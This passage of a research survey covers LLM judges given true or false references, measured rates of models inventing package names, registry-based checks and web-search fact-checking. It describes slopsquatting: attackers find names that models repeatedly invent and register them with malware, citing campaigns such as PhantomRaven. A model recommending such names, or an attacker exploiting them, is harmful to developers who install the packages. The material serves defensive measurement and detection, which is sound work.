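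On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o gave the right verdict 98.5% of the time with the true references and 49.8% with the false ones. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. With false references, the right verdict is to reject the true response and accept the false one, and the judges differed in which of these they managed:

| Judge | True responses rejected | False responses accepted | Overall accuracy |
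|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1% | 30.3% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 23.1% | 47.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 98.8% | 95.3% |

A judge that graded purely from memory would score 0% in both columns. GPT-4o instead rejected most responses of both kinds, as if a response had to match both the reference and its own memory. Qwen 2.5 72B relied more directly on memory, since it accepted 77% of the true responses even though they contradicted the reference.

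Lee and colleagues found good evidence that the conflict between the reference and the judge's memory causes the problem. In a separate test, they used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared, which shows that the judges could follow a false reference when it matched their own answer.

Changing the prompt helped only a little. When Lee and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to base its verdict only on the reference, its drop on SciQ shrank from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Prompting it to reason first increased the drop to 66.2 points. In the Mowgli example, the judge's output noted that the response repeated the reference, but marked it wrong because the true answer was Shere Khan. Training a model to reason did help. Qwen 3 30B scored 49.3% with the false SciQ references, while a version trained to reason scored 85.2%.

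Bing Russell is an absurd answer, so a judge might reasonably treat the reference as mistaken. More plausible false references caused smaller drops in accuracy. When GPT-5 wrote them, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. The drops were also small on questions about facts that change quickly, probably because the judges had weaker memories for the reference to contradict. This is encouraging for operators who supply recent facts, because that is when a judge most needs the reference.

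Sun, Shang and colleagues also found that confident mistakes are the hardest to correct. They asked seven models to judge each claim several times from memory, and treated a model as confident if its verdict never changed. Supplying accurate evidence then corrected between 25% and 44% of the confident mistakes, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 41% of its confident mistakes, compared with 67% of the mistakes it had been unsure about. The models generally took in new facts more readily than they gave up wrong beliefs. Most of the seven were small or fairly old, so newer models may do better, as GPT-5 did in the test with false references.

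### Following a text too little or too much

Other tests can seem to contradict the results of Lee and colleagues, partly because researchers define a correct verdict differently. Lee and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it followed the supplied reference, even a faulty one, while Krumdick and colleagues compared verdicts with the truth. The two tests also used different kinds of faulty reference. Those of Krumdick and colleagues contained a worked solution with a small mistake, while many of those used by Lee and colleagues contradicted a well-known fact.

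Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) report a steep drop for GPT-5.2 in *Task Matters*. They identified what a model believed by asking it the same question in several ways, then gave it passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that a boulder had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might attribute them to Mars's gravity and an absurd one to a dance party.

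In one task, GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its belief, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. Its error was to follow a text it should have ignored, the opposite of a judge's error when it ignores its reference. In another task, the model had to answer only from the passage, even if it disagreed. Its score was about 31 percentage points lower with absurd passages than with passages it agreed with. This is closer to what happened to GPT-4o with false references.

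GPT-5.2 had to understand a passage and choose one of four answers, while GPT-5 had to decide whether a short response matched a reference. These tasks differ from each other and from judging, so both results can be right. They suggest that a model may use a supplied text well in one task and badly in another, so an operator should test a judge on the kind of grading it will do.

Sun, Bai and Dredze tested one judge, GPT-4o, on 50 examples. Its average kappa with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one example, the question was only whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The response repeated a passage's advice to put motor oil on the sore tooth. GPT-4o marked the response as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Sun, Bai and Dredze count this as a mistake, since the judge's task was to compare the response with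 the reference. They suspect that stronger models may be more prone to this problem, but they did not test GPT-5.2 as a judge. The small drop for GPT-5 in the test by Lee and colleagues is better evidence, and it suggests the opposite.

In the test with internet standards, judges made the opposite mistake and trusted a faulty record too much. They made this mistake less often when Shah and colleagues presented the record as an unverified note. GPT-5.5 then caught all 24 of the outdated citations that the record had missed, up from 9 when the record looked authoritative, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 18, up from 1. But GPT-5.5 also wrongly flagged 10 of 48 standards that newer ones had updated without replacing. The record was right about those standards, and GPT-5.5 had flagged none of them when the record looked authoritative.

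An operator can also easily add an option for the judge to report a conflict between its sources. Shah and colleagues added this option in a further test with the faulty record. Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, which would have shown a person which ones to check. GPT-5.5 used it for two, Gemma 4 26B for three and Claude Opus 4.5 for none.

### What reference answers can cover

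Reference answers work best for a fixed set of questions with clear answers. Krumdick and colleagues spent about an hour creating each of the business and finance questions, but they can reuse the references to grade any number of models. An operator who checks a chatbot's replies to customers can't reuse references this way, because customers keep asking new questions.

Open-ended tasks are harder to cover with a reference answer. Krumdick and colleagues used only the maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and left out tasks such as writing a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, because many different responses could be good. Similarly, several good scripts could read the same spreadsheet using different packages. If the reference uses one package and the response uses another, the judge can compare what the two scripts do, but the reference does not show whether the response's package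 exists, so the judge must again rely on its memory.

Reference answers need updating when the facts change. FreshQA, one of the sets that Lee and colleagues used, includes questions about current facts, so they had to specify that they used the version from 18 August 2025. The answer to such a question may be wrong a month later. A web search can supply a newer answer, but a person or program has to run it each time.

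It may be impossible to write the full answer for an agent's work in advance. A judge can compare an agent's message about a refund with the shop's instruction to issue it, but not with the shop's database. To write a reference that covers the database, someone would have to check the database after the agent finished, and they would then already know whether the refund was there.

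## Checking package names against a registry

A program can check a package name after the model responds by looking it up in the registry, which lists the real packages, so nobody has to write a reference answer in advance. Researchers use these look-ups to measure how often models invent packages, and developers can use them to catch an invented name before anyone installs it. The look-up is simple, but small mistakes in the steps around it can produce many wrong verdicts.

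### How often models invent packages

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent package names, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024. The models wrote 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The invented packages had 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented packages was 21.7% for open models and 5.2% for commercial ones, and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

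Churilov put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026. The first results appeared in May. In November, Churilov checked the names again against the live registries, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The corrected figures give the share of package mentions that were invented:

| Model | All mentions | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% |
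| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% |

The overall rates of the last three models are too close to tell apart statistically. The best model only matches GPT-4 Turbo, so the clearest progress since 2024 is among open models, represented here by DeepSeek V3.2. The comparison is rough because the two studies collected package names differently. Only 7% of the outputs in the older study contained an install command, so Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model which packages its code needed. Churilov took the names from the responses themselves.

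The rate also depends on what the models are asked to do. In Churilov's test, the models invented 2% to 3% of the packages they mentioned in answers to real questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and about 5% in answers to questions that another model wrote from package descriptions. In *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) found no invented imports in 1,134 programs that six models wrote for realistic tasks. Those tasks mostly involve well-known libraries, so the models had less need to guess a name.

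### Why repeated inventions matter

An invented name that a model produces only once is mostly a nuisance, since the installer reports an error and the developer looks for another package. Slopsquatting depends on invented names that a model produces repeatedly, which an attacker can find by asking it common programming questions.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had led a model to invent a package and asked each one ten more times. The same name appeared all ten times for 43% of the questions and never reappeared for 39%. Most invented names in their study came from only one of the 16 models. But Churilov found 104 names that all five newer models invented, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. More than half of the 104 differ by a single character from a real package. Churilov estimates that a survey on this scale costs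 about $1,160 in model usage, and registering a name is free.

Attackers cannot register some of these names. Four of the 104 are JavaScript names that begin with `@ember/`, and npm lets only the organisation behind the Ember framework publish under that prefix. PyPI also blocks some names.

Developers do install invented packages. Spracklen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a security researcher published a harmless dummy package under a name that models had invented. It received more than 30,000 downloads from PyPI in three months. The Czech Root.cz article *Pětina balíčků nabízených AI neexistuje. Útočníci je vytvoří a doplní malwarem* identifies the name as `huggingface-cli`, which models recommended instead of the real `huggingface_hub`, and adds that Alibaba had copied the mistaken command into one project's documentation. Download counts can include automated copying,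 so they do not show how many people would have run the code.

Invented names can also spread between projects. Mynavi News' *AIが「存在しないパッケージ」を推薦、20万種類超を確認 新たな攻撃の入口に* (2026) describes the invented name `react-codeshift`, apparently a blend of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. The name first appeared in AI-written instructions for coding agents and spread to 237 GitHub projects through copies of those instructions. A researcher registered it to keep attackers from taking it, and the package was then downloaded.

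Actual attacks are harder to count. Koi Security uncovered PhantomRaven in October 2025, and Root.cz describes it as one of the first large campaigns in which researchers recognised this pattern. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study. One package carried malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a reservation. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22.

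### How the check works

A program has to turn a model's response into a list of package names before it can look anything up. The table shows how it should treat five lines that might appear in a response with Python code:

| Line in the response | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `import os` | recognises a standard-library module | nothing to look up |
| `import cv2` | maps the import to opencv-python | found |
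| `from sklearn.cluster import KMeans` | keeps `sklearn` and maps it to scikit-learn | found |
| `pip install Scikit_Learn` | normalises the spelling to scikit-learn | found |
| `pip install google-protobuf` | looks up exactly this name | not found |

The last line is an example from Liu, Liu and colleagues' *PackMonitor* (2026). Python programs import Google's Protocol Buffers library as `google.protobuf`, but the package is called protobuf, and google-protobuf was not in the PyPI list they used.

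The program first extracts names from install commands and import statements. It should read only the code, because ordinary sentences also contain words like "install". Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a checker for small models that developers run on their own computers. Its first version searched the whole response and treated words such as "github" as packages. Another bug made the checker report "and" as an invented package when it read "Install requests, flask and pandas."

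Their system prompted the model again whenever the checker flagged a name, and stopped if the second attempt also failed. Both attempts failed the check on 79% of prompts at first, on 57% after they limited the search to code, and on 30% after they added a table of import names. The three versions ran on overlapping but different sets of prompts, and the last also used updated classifiers, so the figures show only roughly how much each change helped.

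Extraction can also miss names. Churilov read only the first package after each `pip install` and skipped requirements files, which list the packages a project needs. So the true rates may be somewhat higher.

Next, the program drops standard-library modules. Djire and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had inflated Python rates by skipping this step. Churilov's original results did not have this problem, because none of the names counted as invented were standard-library modules.

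Import names that differ from package names caused more of the errors. Python code that uses opencv-python correctly says `import cv2`, so a program that looks up "cv2" as a package name checks the wrong name. Churilov's first version made this mistake with many packages. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections removed 296 of 1,394 mentions of supposedly invented packages, and 189 of those 296 were correct imports. Churilov used a public table of about 1,157 import names to find them, so some rarer ones probably still count as inventions.

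This mapping is safe for imports but not for install commands. If a response contains `pip install cv2`, the installer fetches whatever PyPI lists as cv2. A program that replaced the name with opencv-python would approve the command even if an attacker owned cv2. Raj and Sahu reduce this risk by using their table only when PyPI does not list the original name. Churilov is stricter and never excuses a name in an install command. This rule seems better because an attacker could still register a name that PyPI does not list.

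The program then normalises the spelling. PyPI ignores capital letters and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as the same character, so `Scikit_Learn` and `scikit-learn` are one package. The program must also query the registry that the installer will use. A search of all registries would have found mlj, a real Julia tool, but would not have shown that a Python developer could not install it as recommended.

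### When the look-up fails

A registry normally returns the status code 200 for a name it lists and 404 for one it does not. A timeout, server error or rate-limit refusal does not show whether the name is listed, yet researchers have handled these failed requests in very different ways.

In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied install commands for Go, a language whose installer fetches packages by web address. They counted a package as hallucinated if its address was unreachable, so a temporary network fault could have led them to count a real package as hallucinated. When Hillah and colleagues labelled their test data, they treated a package as real if the request failed. Churilov recorded such cases as unknown.

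The choice matters less if few requests fail. Churilov made 14,821 requests, at most one per second to each server, and got no server errors or refusals. Churilov also looked up each name through two services, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as missing only if all four results agreed. An operator checking a single response may not need as much repetition, but should still keep "unknown" as a separate result and retry later.

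### Which date counts

The program also needs to record when the model wrote the response and when the look-up took place, because the registry can change in between. For example, a model might recommend a package that does not exist on 24 April, and somebody might register the name on 1 May.

| Look-up | Result | Conclusion about the response |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | not found | the model invented the name |
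| 8 May, ignoring the creation date | found | the model named a real package (wrong) |
| 8 May, using the creation date | found, created on 1 May | the model invented the name, and somebody registered it a week later |

Churilov checks whether a package existed on the date of the response, because registering the name later doesn't change the model's mistake. Otherwise a model's hallucination rate would fall whenever someone registered a name it had invented, and attackers could make the model look more accurate. A developer who wants to install the package on 8 May needs to know what is in the registry that day. For that developer, the name has become more dangerous because the installer will now find something to download.

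The registries supply the necessary dates. npm records when each package was created. For PyPI, Churilov used the date of the package's earliest file, which can be later than the package's creation if the owner has deleted older files.

Churilov's corrections show how much the dates matter. The first version compared the names with old package lists. Churilov then checked 2,464 of the names against the live registries and found that 161 belonged to packages that had existed before the models mentioned them, so the old lists had made correct recommendations look invented. Another 25 were invented names that someone registered afterwards, and a live look-up without dates would have counted them as real.

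Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, use an earlier date. They also count a package as hallucinated if it was first registered after the model's training cutoff, since the model could not have learned about it in training. If the cutoff is unknown, they use the date 90 days before the model's release. With this rule, they found hallucinated packages in 0.22% to 46.15% of responses, depending on the model and programming language. These figures come from older models and are shares of responses, not of package mentions, so they are not directly comparable with Churilov's.

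The two rules disagree about packages registered between the training cutoff and the response. If a model with a January cutoff names a package in April that someone registered in March, Churilov counts it as real and Krishna and colleagues count it as hallucinated. Krishna and colleagues' rule can catch a lucky guess, or a name that an attacker registered because an earlier model kept inventing it. The rule works less well for a model that can search the web, because the model may have found the new package in a search.

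### Dated lists

A live look-up gives the current answer, but another researcher may get a different one a month later. garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for security weaknesses, uses saved package lists instead. Its default lists for Python, JavaScript and Ruby date from 31 October 2024, its Rust list from 7 March 2025, and its lists for Dart, Perl and Raku from 11 August 2025. Two teams that use the same list will reach the same verdict on the same response, whenever they run the test.

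garak's documentation warns of errors in both directions. If the list is older than the model's training data, the tool can flag real packages that the model learned about later. If the list is newer, it may contain packages that somebody created after the model was trained, and the tool can miss inventions that happen to match them. There is also a setting for a cutoff date, which is empty by default. It presumably lets operators leave out later packages, as Krishna and colleagues did.

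Lists of package names go out of date quickly. Krishna and colleagues counted 604,814 packages on PyPI in January 2025, and the July 2026 list that Churilov used had about 857,000. A program with the older list would lack roughly 250,000 names. An older list is still suitable for comparing models trained on data of about the same age, provided the researchers report its date, but not for deciding whether to install a package today.

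### Preventing invented names

Instead of checking names afterwards, developers can try to stop models from inventing them. Liu and colleagues compare several methods on two older coding models. All the figures except those in the last row come from Spracklen and colleagues:

| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Model checks its own names | 13.04% | 25.51% |
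| Retrieval of real package names | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| Output restricted to listed names | 0% | 0% |

In the self-check, the model judged whether each package was valid and tried again, up to five times, if it judged one invalid. It was therefore acting as an LLM judge of its own output, without outside information. CodeLlama tended to call most packages valid, so it rarely corrected anything, and its hallucination rate fell only from 26.28% to 25.51%.

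To test retrieval, Spracklen and colleagues built a database that matched 20,000 popular Python packages with questions each package could help answer, then added the five closest matches to each prompt. This lowered DeepSeek Coder's package hallucination rate from 16.14% to 12.24%. Hallucinations remained because the model could still ignore the suggestions, and the right package might not be among them.

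Liu and colleagues also ran their own tests on five models, using a program that keeps generating new coding tasks. Self-checking lowered the rate for all five models and did better than retrieval for four of them. Retrieval slightly raised the rate for Qwen2.5-Coder, from 3.25% to 3.33%, a difference of only two mentions of invented packages. Neither method removed the problem, and which one works better evidently depends on the model and the questions.

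Fine-tuning, which here meant training the models further on answers without invented packages, worked much better but damaged their general ability to code. DeepSeek Coder's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 72.6% to 45.7%. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) describes a newer method that searches for prompts that still produce invented names and trains the model to suppress those names. The method cut hallucination rates by 88% without lowering scores on coding benchmarks. Like the simpler checks, it uses the registry to decide which names are real, so an invented name that an attacker had already registered could count as valid during training.

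PackMonitor, the system that Liu and colleagues built, restricts the model while it writes. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns each possible next token a probability. After `pip install`, PackMonitor allows only tokens that can still lead to a name on its list of 706,618 PyPI packages. If A is the set of allowed tokens and p(v) is the original probability of token v, the new probability is

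p′(v) = p(v) ÷ (sum of p(w) over all w in A), if v is in A; otherwise 0

Suppose the list contained only numpy, numba and pandas, and the model had written "num". If it gave "eric" a probability of 0.5, "py" 0.3 and "ba" 0.2, PackMonitor would rule out "eric" and raise the others to 0.6 and 0.4. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry. In the paper's tests, PackMonitor added 0.06 to 0.58 seconds per response and left the HumanEval scores unchanged.

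The rate of zero follows from the design, because the same list determines both what the model may write and what counts as real. But in the example, a model that would otherwise write numeric, a nonexistent package, has to recommend numpy or numba instead, even if neither suits the task. PackMonitor covers only `pip install` commands, so a model can still invent a name in an import or a requirements file. PackMonitor also needs control over the model's choice of tokens, which companies that sell access to closed models may not offer.

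### What a listed name leaves open

A successful look-up shows only that the registry lists a package under that name. The package may not be the one the user needs, and it may not be safe.

*Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to extract tables from PDF files. The user needs tabula-py, but a model may recommend `pip install tabula`. PyPI lists a package called tabula, but that package formats text tables and was last released in November 2012. Schipper checked four such names on 2 September 2026, and PyPI listed all of them. A judge could probably catch this mistake if its prompt included PyPI's description of the package to compare with the user's request.

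Other names belong to people with no connection to the software a developer expects. Krishna and colleagues found that the Ruby package langchain did not appear to come from the LangChain project, whose own package is langchainrb. They also found arangodb, a placeholder that a security engineer had registered to keep attackers out. Its description warns users that they should have checked the code ChatGPT gave them. Both names pass an existence check, but neither package is what the user wants.

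Registries also differ in how they handle removed malware. npm replaces a malicious package with a placeholder, so the name still exists. Churilov found that the models had recommended 13 such names, as well as ten Python names that had old malware records and were gone from PyPI. A program should therefore check both the registry and a database of known malicious packages, such as OSV. These databases can list only packages that someone has already reported.

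Many companies keep internal packages in private registries, so a program that checks only PyPI would wrongly report these packages as invented. An attacker can also publish a package on PyPI under an internal package's name, and a badly configured installer may fetch the public version. The program therefore has to check the registries that the company's installer uses and confirm which one would supply the package.

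Spracklen and colleagues consider comparing package names with a list only a superficial remedy, because the check approves an invented name as soon as an attacker publishes a package under it. The check cannot establish that a package is safe, but it would have stopped nearly all the invented names in Churilov's study, since almost 99% of them were still unregistered about six months later.

### Looking beyond existence

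Raj and Sahu's result seems much less reassuring. Their system first checks whether PyPI lists a package. If it does, a classifier trained on examples of real and hallucinated packages assesses it using ten features of its name and PyPI record. They ran the system on code that two Llama models wrote for 300 prompts. It flagged 179 package names, counting repeats, but PyPI already listed 90 of them (50.3%), so an existence check alone would have missed those 90.

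This is consistent with Churilov's figure of about 1% because the two studies count different things. Churilov started with names that were missing when the models produced them and counted how many of those names people later registered. Raj and Sahu also flagged packages that had been on PyPI all along. They used smaller models too, and designed 105 of their 300 prompts to provoke invented names.

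The number of dangerous names is probably well below the 90 flagged. Raj and Sahu did not check the flagged packages individually, and 36 of the 90 flags were for a single name, pil, which is the correct import name for the image library Pillow (`import PIL`). The flagged names faiss, tabula, haystack, camelot and skimage are also correct import names for real packages that have different names on PyPI. These six names account for 54 of the 90 flags. They are a problem in an install command but not in an import, and Raj and Sahu do not say how many came from each. The classifier also flagged taskgraph, which they identify as a Mozilla project.

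The second check doesn't need machine learning either. The classifier relied mostly on two features, the number of maintainers and whether the package had a link to GitHub. A simple rule using only these two scored an average F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the classifier. Both scores come from very small tests, with 2 to 12 hallucinated packages per model. Either method can flag new legitimate packages by mistake, because they often lack the same features. An attacker can also easily add a GitHub link.

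When the smaller Llama model failed twice, the system passed the prompt to a larger model from the same family, which produced clean code in only 14 of 85 cases. The two models often invented the same package names. Raj and Sahu suggest using a model from a different family but did not test this.

Hillah and colleagues turn the result of a look-up into a probability that the package is either invented or an attacker's, instead of a simple yes or no:

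| Result of the look-up | Starting probability | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not found | 0.98 | 98 | 2 |
| Not found, but one character away from a real package | 0.99 | 99 | 1 |
| Request failed | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Found, less than 180 days old, with a single release | 0.40 | 4 | 6 |
| Found, less than 180 days old, with no author named | 0.30 | 3 | 7 |
| Found, less than 180 days old, with almost no description | 0.25 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

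If a package shows several of the last three signs, the system uses the highest probability. The numbers a and b determine how quickly the probability changes as people check the warnings. After s correct warnings and f false ones, it becomes

(a + s) ÷ (a + b + s + f)

One example is pyzenith, a machine-learning package that first appeared on PyPI in December 2025 and named no author. Its starting probability is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.30. If a person finds the package is legitimate, the probability for future packages with the same sign falls to 3 ÷ 11, or about 0.27. After 20 false warnings and no correct ones, it would be 0.10. For names that PyPI does not list, 20 false warnings would lower the probability only from 0.98 to 0.82.

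Hillah and colleagues tested the system on 1,734 programs, including 600 written in response to prompts about obscure or invented libraries. Checking for signs of a suspicious package added ten warnings, all about pyzenith or another package, chartcraft. The prompts had asked for these libraries by name, so the models had not invented them. OSV had no malware record for either package, and Hillah and colleagues stress that both may be legitimate.

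The test could not show whether these warnings help, because the correct answers came from a PyPI look-up. Every warning about a listed package therefore counted as a mistake, and a plain look-up was guaranteed a perfect score. With the extra warnings, precision fell from 0.956 to 0.915, while recall stayed at 0.881. A fairer test would need packages that people had inspected and labelled as safe or harmful.

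An operator can still act on the probabilities. Hillah and colleagues suggest blocking a package automatically if its probability is above 0.90 and sending it to a person if it is between 0.20 and 0.90. A name that PyPI does not list would be blocked, while pyzenith and any failed request would go to a person. But the starting probabilities for new packages are Hillah and colleagues' own estimates, so 0.30 does not mean that three in ten such packages have turned out to be harmful.

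## Checking factual prose by searching the web

A judge can check whether a package exists by looking it up in a registry, but there is no similar list of true statements about history, medicine or the news. The evidence is spread over many web pages, some wrong or out of date, and one sentence can contain several claims that need separate checks.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers et al., 2025) gives an example of two responses about the architecture of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The tower has nine storeys in one response and eight in the other. A judge can see from the text that they disagree, but it has to remember or look up which is right. Both responses credit Bonanno Pisano with the design, but the second adds that some sources suggest Giovanni di Simone may have contributed, so a search may return pages that disagree.

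The usual method is to split the response into single facts, rewrite each fact so that it makes sense on its own, search for evidence, label the fact as supported or not, and combine the labels into a score.

### From a response to a score

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set out a method of splitting text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checking each one. The paper applied the method to biographies written by models, using Wikipedia as the source. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei and colleagues, 2024), uses Google Search instead. A language model splits the response into facts, drops those irrelevant to the question, searches for the rest and decides whether the results support them.

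Suppose a response reads: "The Leaning Tower of Pisa is a bell tower. Its construction began in 1173 and ended in 1372. It has nine storeys, and its builders first planned a height of about 60 metres." A checker might produce this table:

| Fact, rewritten to stand alone | Search results | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Leaning Tower of Pisa is a bell tower. | pages agree | supported |
| Construction of the Leaning Tower of Pisa began in 1173. | pages agree | supported |
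| Construction of the Leaning Tower of Pisa ended in 1372. | pages agree | supported |
| The Leaning Tower of Pisa has nine storeys. | pages give eight | not supported |
| The builders of the Leaning Tower of Pisa first planned a height of about 60 metres. | pages give only the actual height, about 56 metres | not supported |

Min and colleagues define the score of a response as

score = number of supported facts ÷ number of all facts

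The example scores 3/5, or 0.6. A model's FActScore is its average over the prompts it answers.

This is a measure of precision, so a model can raise its score by saying less. A response that stated only that the tower is a bell tower would score 1. Wei and colleagues therefore added a form of recall, for which an operator chooses the number of supported facts, K, that a full answer should contain:

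recall = supported facts ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

They combine this with precision in an F1 score. With K = 10, the example has a recall of 0.3 and an F1 of 0.4, while the one-fact response has an F1 of 0.18. The result depends on K, and the right length for an answer varies by question.

The formula also gives every fact the same weight. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version of the method for open models, lists this as one of three assumptions. The others are that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the information in the source does not conflict or overlap. Equal weighting matters most in fields such as medicine, where a wrong dose is far more serious than a wrong publication year. The assumption about conflicts is reasonable for a curated source, but much less so for the whole web.

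### Splitting and rewriting

A careless rewrite can turn a true statement into a false one. If the checker shortened the last fact in the example to "The Leaning Tower of Pisa is about 60 metres tall", the search results would contradict it, although the response never gave that as the actual height. Dropping "some sources suggest" would similarly turn a cautious remark about Giovanni di Simone into a firm claim.

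OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's pre-release tests, includes prompts designed to limit this problem. OpenAI's o3 model first lists the claims in a response, replacing pronouns with names. Other instances of o3 then check the claims in groups of ten, given the original question and response. If the evidence contradicts a listed claim but not the original response, the checker should not count an error.

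A model without web access may write that it is "not finding" any awards for an author, and the first step may rewrite this as "The author has won no awards." In its prompts, OpenAI tells the checker to watch for such rewrites when the tested model had no web access, and not to mark statements about what the web contains as errors.

### Searching and reading the results

FActScore labels a fact "supported" only if the chosen source supports it, so a true fact that Wikipedia omits counts the same as an invented one. In the example, the pages contradict the claim of nine storeys but don't mention the planned height, and both facts are labelled "not supported".

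OpenAI's checker can answer "true", "false" or "unsure", and it should choose "unsure" if the evidence is inconclusive. If the planned height were marked "unsure" and left out of the score, the example response would get 3/4 instead of 3/5. The operator has to decide how to score unsure claims, because leaving them out can hide made-up claims too obscure for any web page to contradict.

The choice of source also affects the verdicts. *FactAlign* (2024) tested a version of SAFE that searches Wikipedia instead of Google to save money. Over a set of responses, its counts had a correlation with the original SAFE counts of 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported facts. The paper describes the effect as very small, but it was larger for unsupported facts, which are the ones a judge most needs to get right.

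More searching can help if the first results are poor. According to *SAGE* (2025), most of these systems search for a fact without revising the query. The paper proposes a judge that summarises what it finds, considers what is still missing and searches again, though the extra searches cost more. OpenAI allows up to three searches per claim and asks for the address of each page and the relevant extract, so that a person can check the evidence.

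A model still has to interpret the pages it finds, even when they are good. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that their fact-checker relies on the LLM's judgement of the search results and does not separately check whether the pages are right. An outdated page can therefore mislead it in the same way as the faulty record of internet standards. A judge may also answer from memory when a page contradicts it, as happened with most of the confident mistakes that Sun, Shang and colleagues tried to correct.

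Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's labels for 16,011 facts with labels from human annotators. SAFE sometimes did better than the annotators, who were not experts, so human labels are a doubtful standard for this task. A test with known errors can give clearer results. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that SAFE's results depend on the language model and what Google Search can find.

### Planted errors in long answers

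Findeis and colleagues, from the University of Cambridge and Apple, built such a test. They took 100 questions from LongFact, a set GPT-4 wrote for the work on SAFE, and had GPT-4o-mini answer each twice, in five or eight sentences. They then planted one to three errors, such as a wrong name, number or date, in one answer and corrected any obvious errors in the other, trying not to change the style of either. A judge was right if it preferred the answer without the planted errors, so guessing would score 50%.

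Their system first has an LLM answer a fixed set of questions about each response, such as whether running code might help check it. Depending on the answers, the system runs a fact-checker modelled on SAFE, a code interpreter or an arithmetic checker. The LLM then chooses between the two responses using the tool results. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge without tools. If tools seem useful for only one response, it chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the tools.

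They compared this system with several ordinary judges. One had a simple prompt that asked only for the better text. Another used the much more detailed prompt from ArenaHard, a widely used test of chat models. The table gives the share of pairs on which each judge agreed with the known answer, including results from two of their tests with code and maths:

| Task | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
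|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Hard programming problems | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH problems | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH problems | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

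On the factual answers, the improvement from 63% to 81% is 18 of the 100 pairs. The improvement from 78% to 80% is two pairs, which could easily be chance.

The two figures with tools, 81% and 80%, come from almost the same system. Findeis and colleagues reused the same tool results and final verdicts for both, and changed only the ordinary judge that takes over when no tool seems useful, which happened for about 2% of these pairs. The comparison therefore shows that a well-prompted judge without search did nearly as well as the search system, but not how well a judge would do with both the detailed prompt and the search results.

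Three people also judged the pairs. When they chose one of the answers, they were right 76.83% of the time on average, but they called 18% of the pairs a tie. If each tie counts as half right, their score is about 72%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that people may tire or run short of time, and cite earlier research in which an assertive style led people to notice fewer errors.

Tools made the largest difference for code, where the ordinary judges did worse than guessing. The wrong solutions in that test came from GPT-4, and the judges may have preferred them because their style resembled the judges' own output. Judges with tools could run the code, which gave them evidence that did not depend on style. But on a set of school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the judge with the detailed prompt and no tools beat every version of the system with tools.

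The system also has to recognise when its tools won't help. On general chat and safety questions, it passed 73.9% of the pairs to the ordinary judge and scored less than two percentage points below that judge alone. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 of its mistakes on these questions and found that it had used the wrong tool in nine. In some of those nine, it fact-checked two responses to a dangerous request and chose the more accurate one, when it should have chosen the one that refused.

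### Why the prompt made so much difference

The detailed prompt raised GPT-4o's agreement from 63% to 78% without giving it any information about the Leaning Tower or the other subjects. GPT-4o must therefore have already had enough information in memory to reject many of the planted errors, but it didn't use that information with the simple prompt. Its accuracy with that prompt was well below the bound set by its memory.

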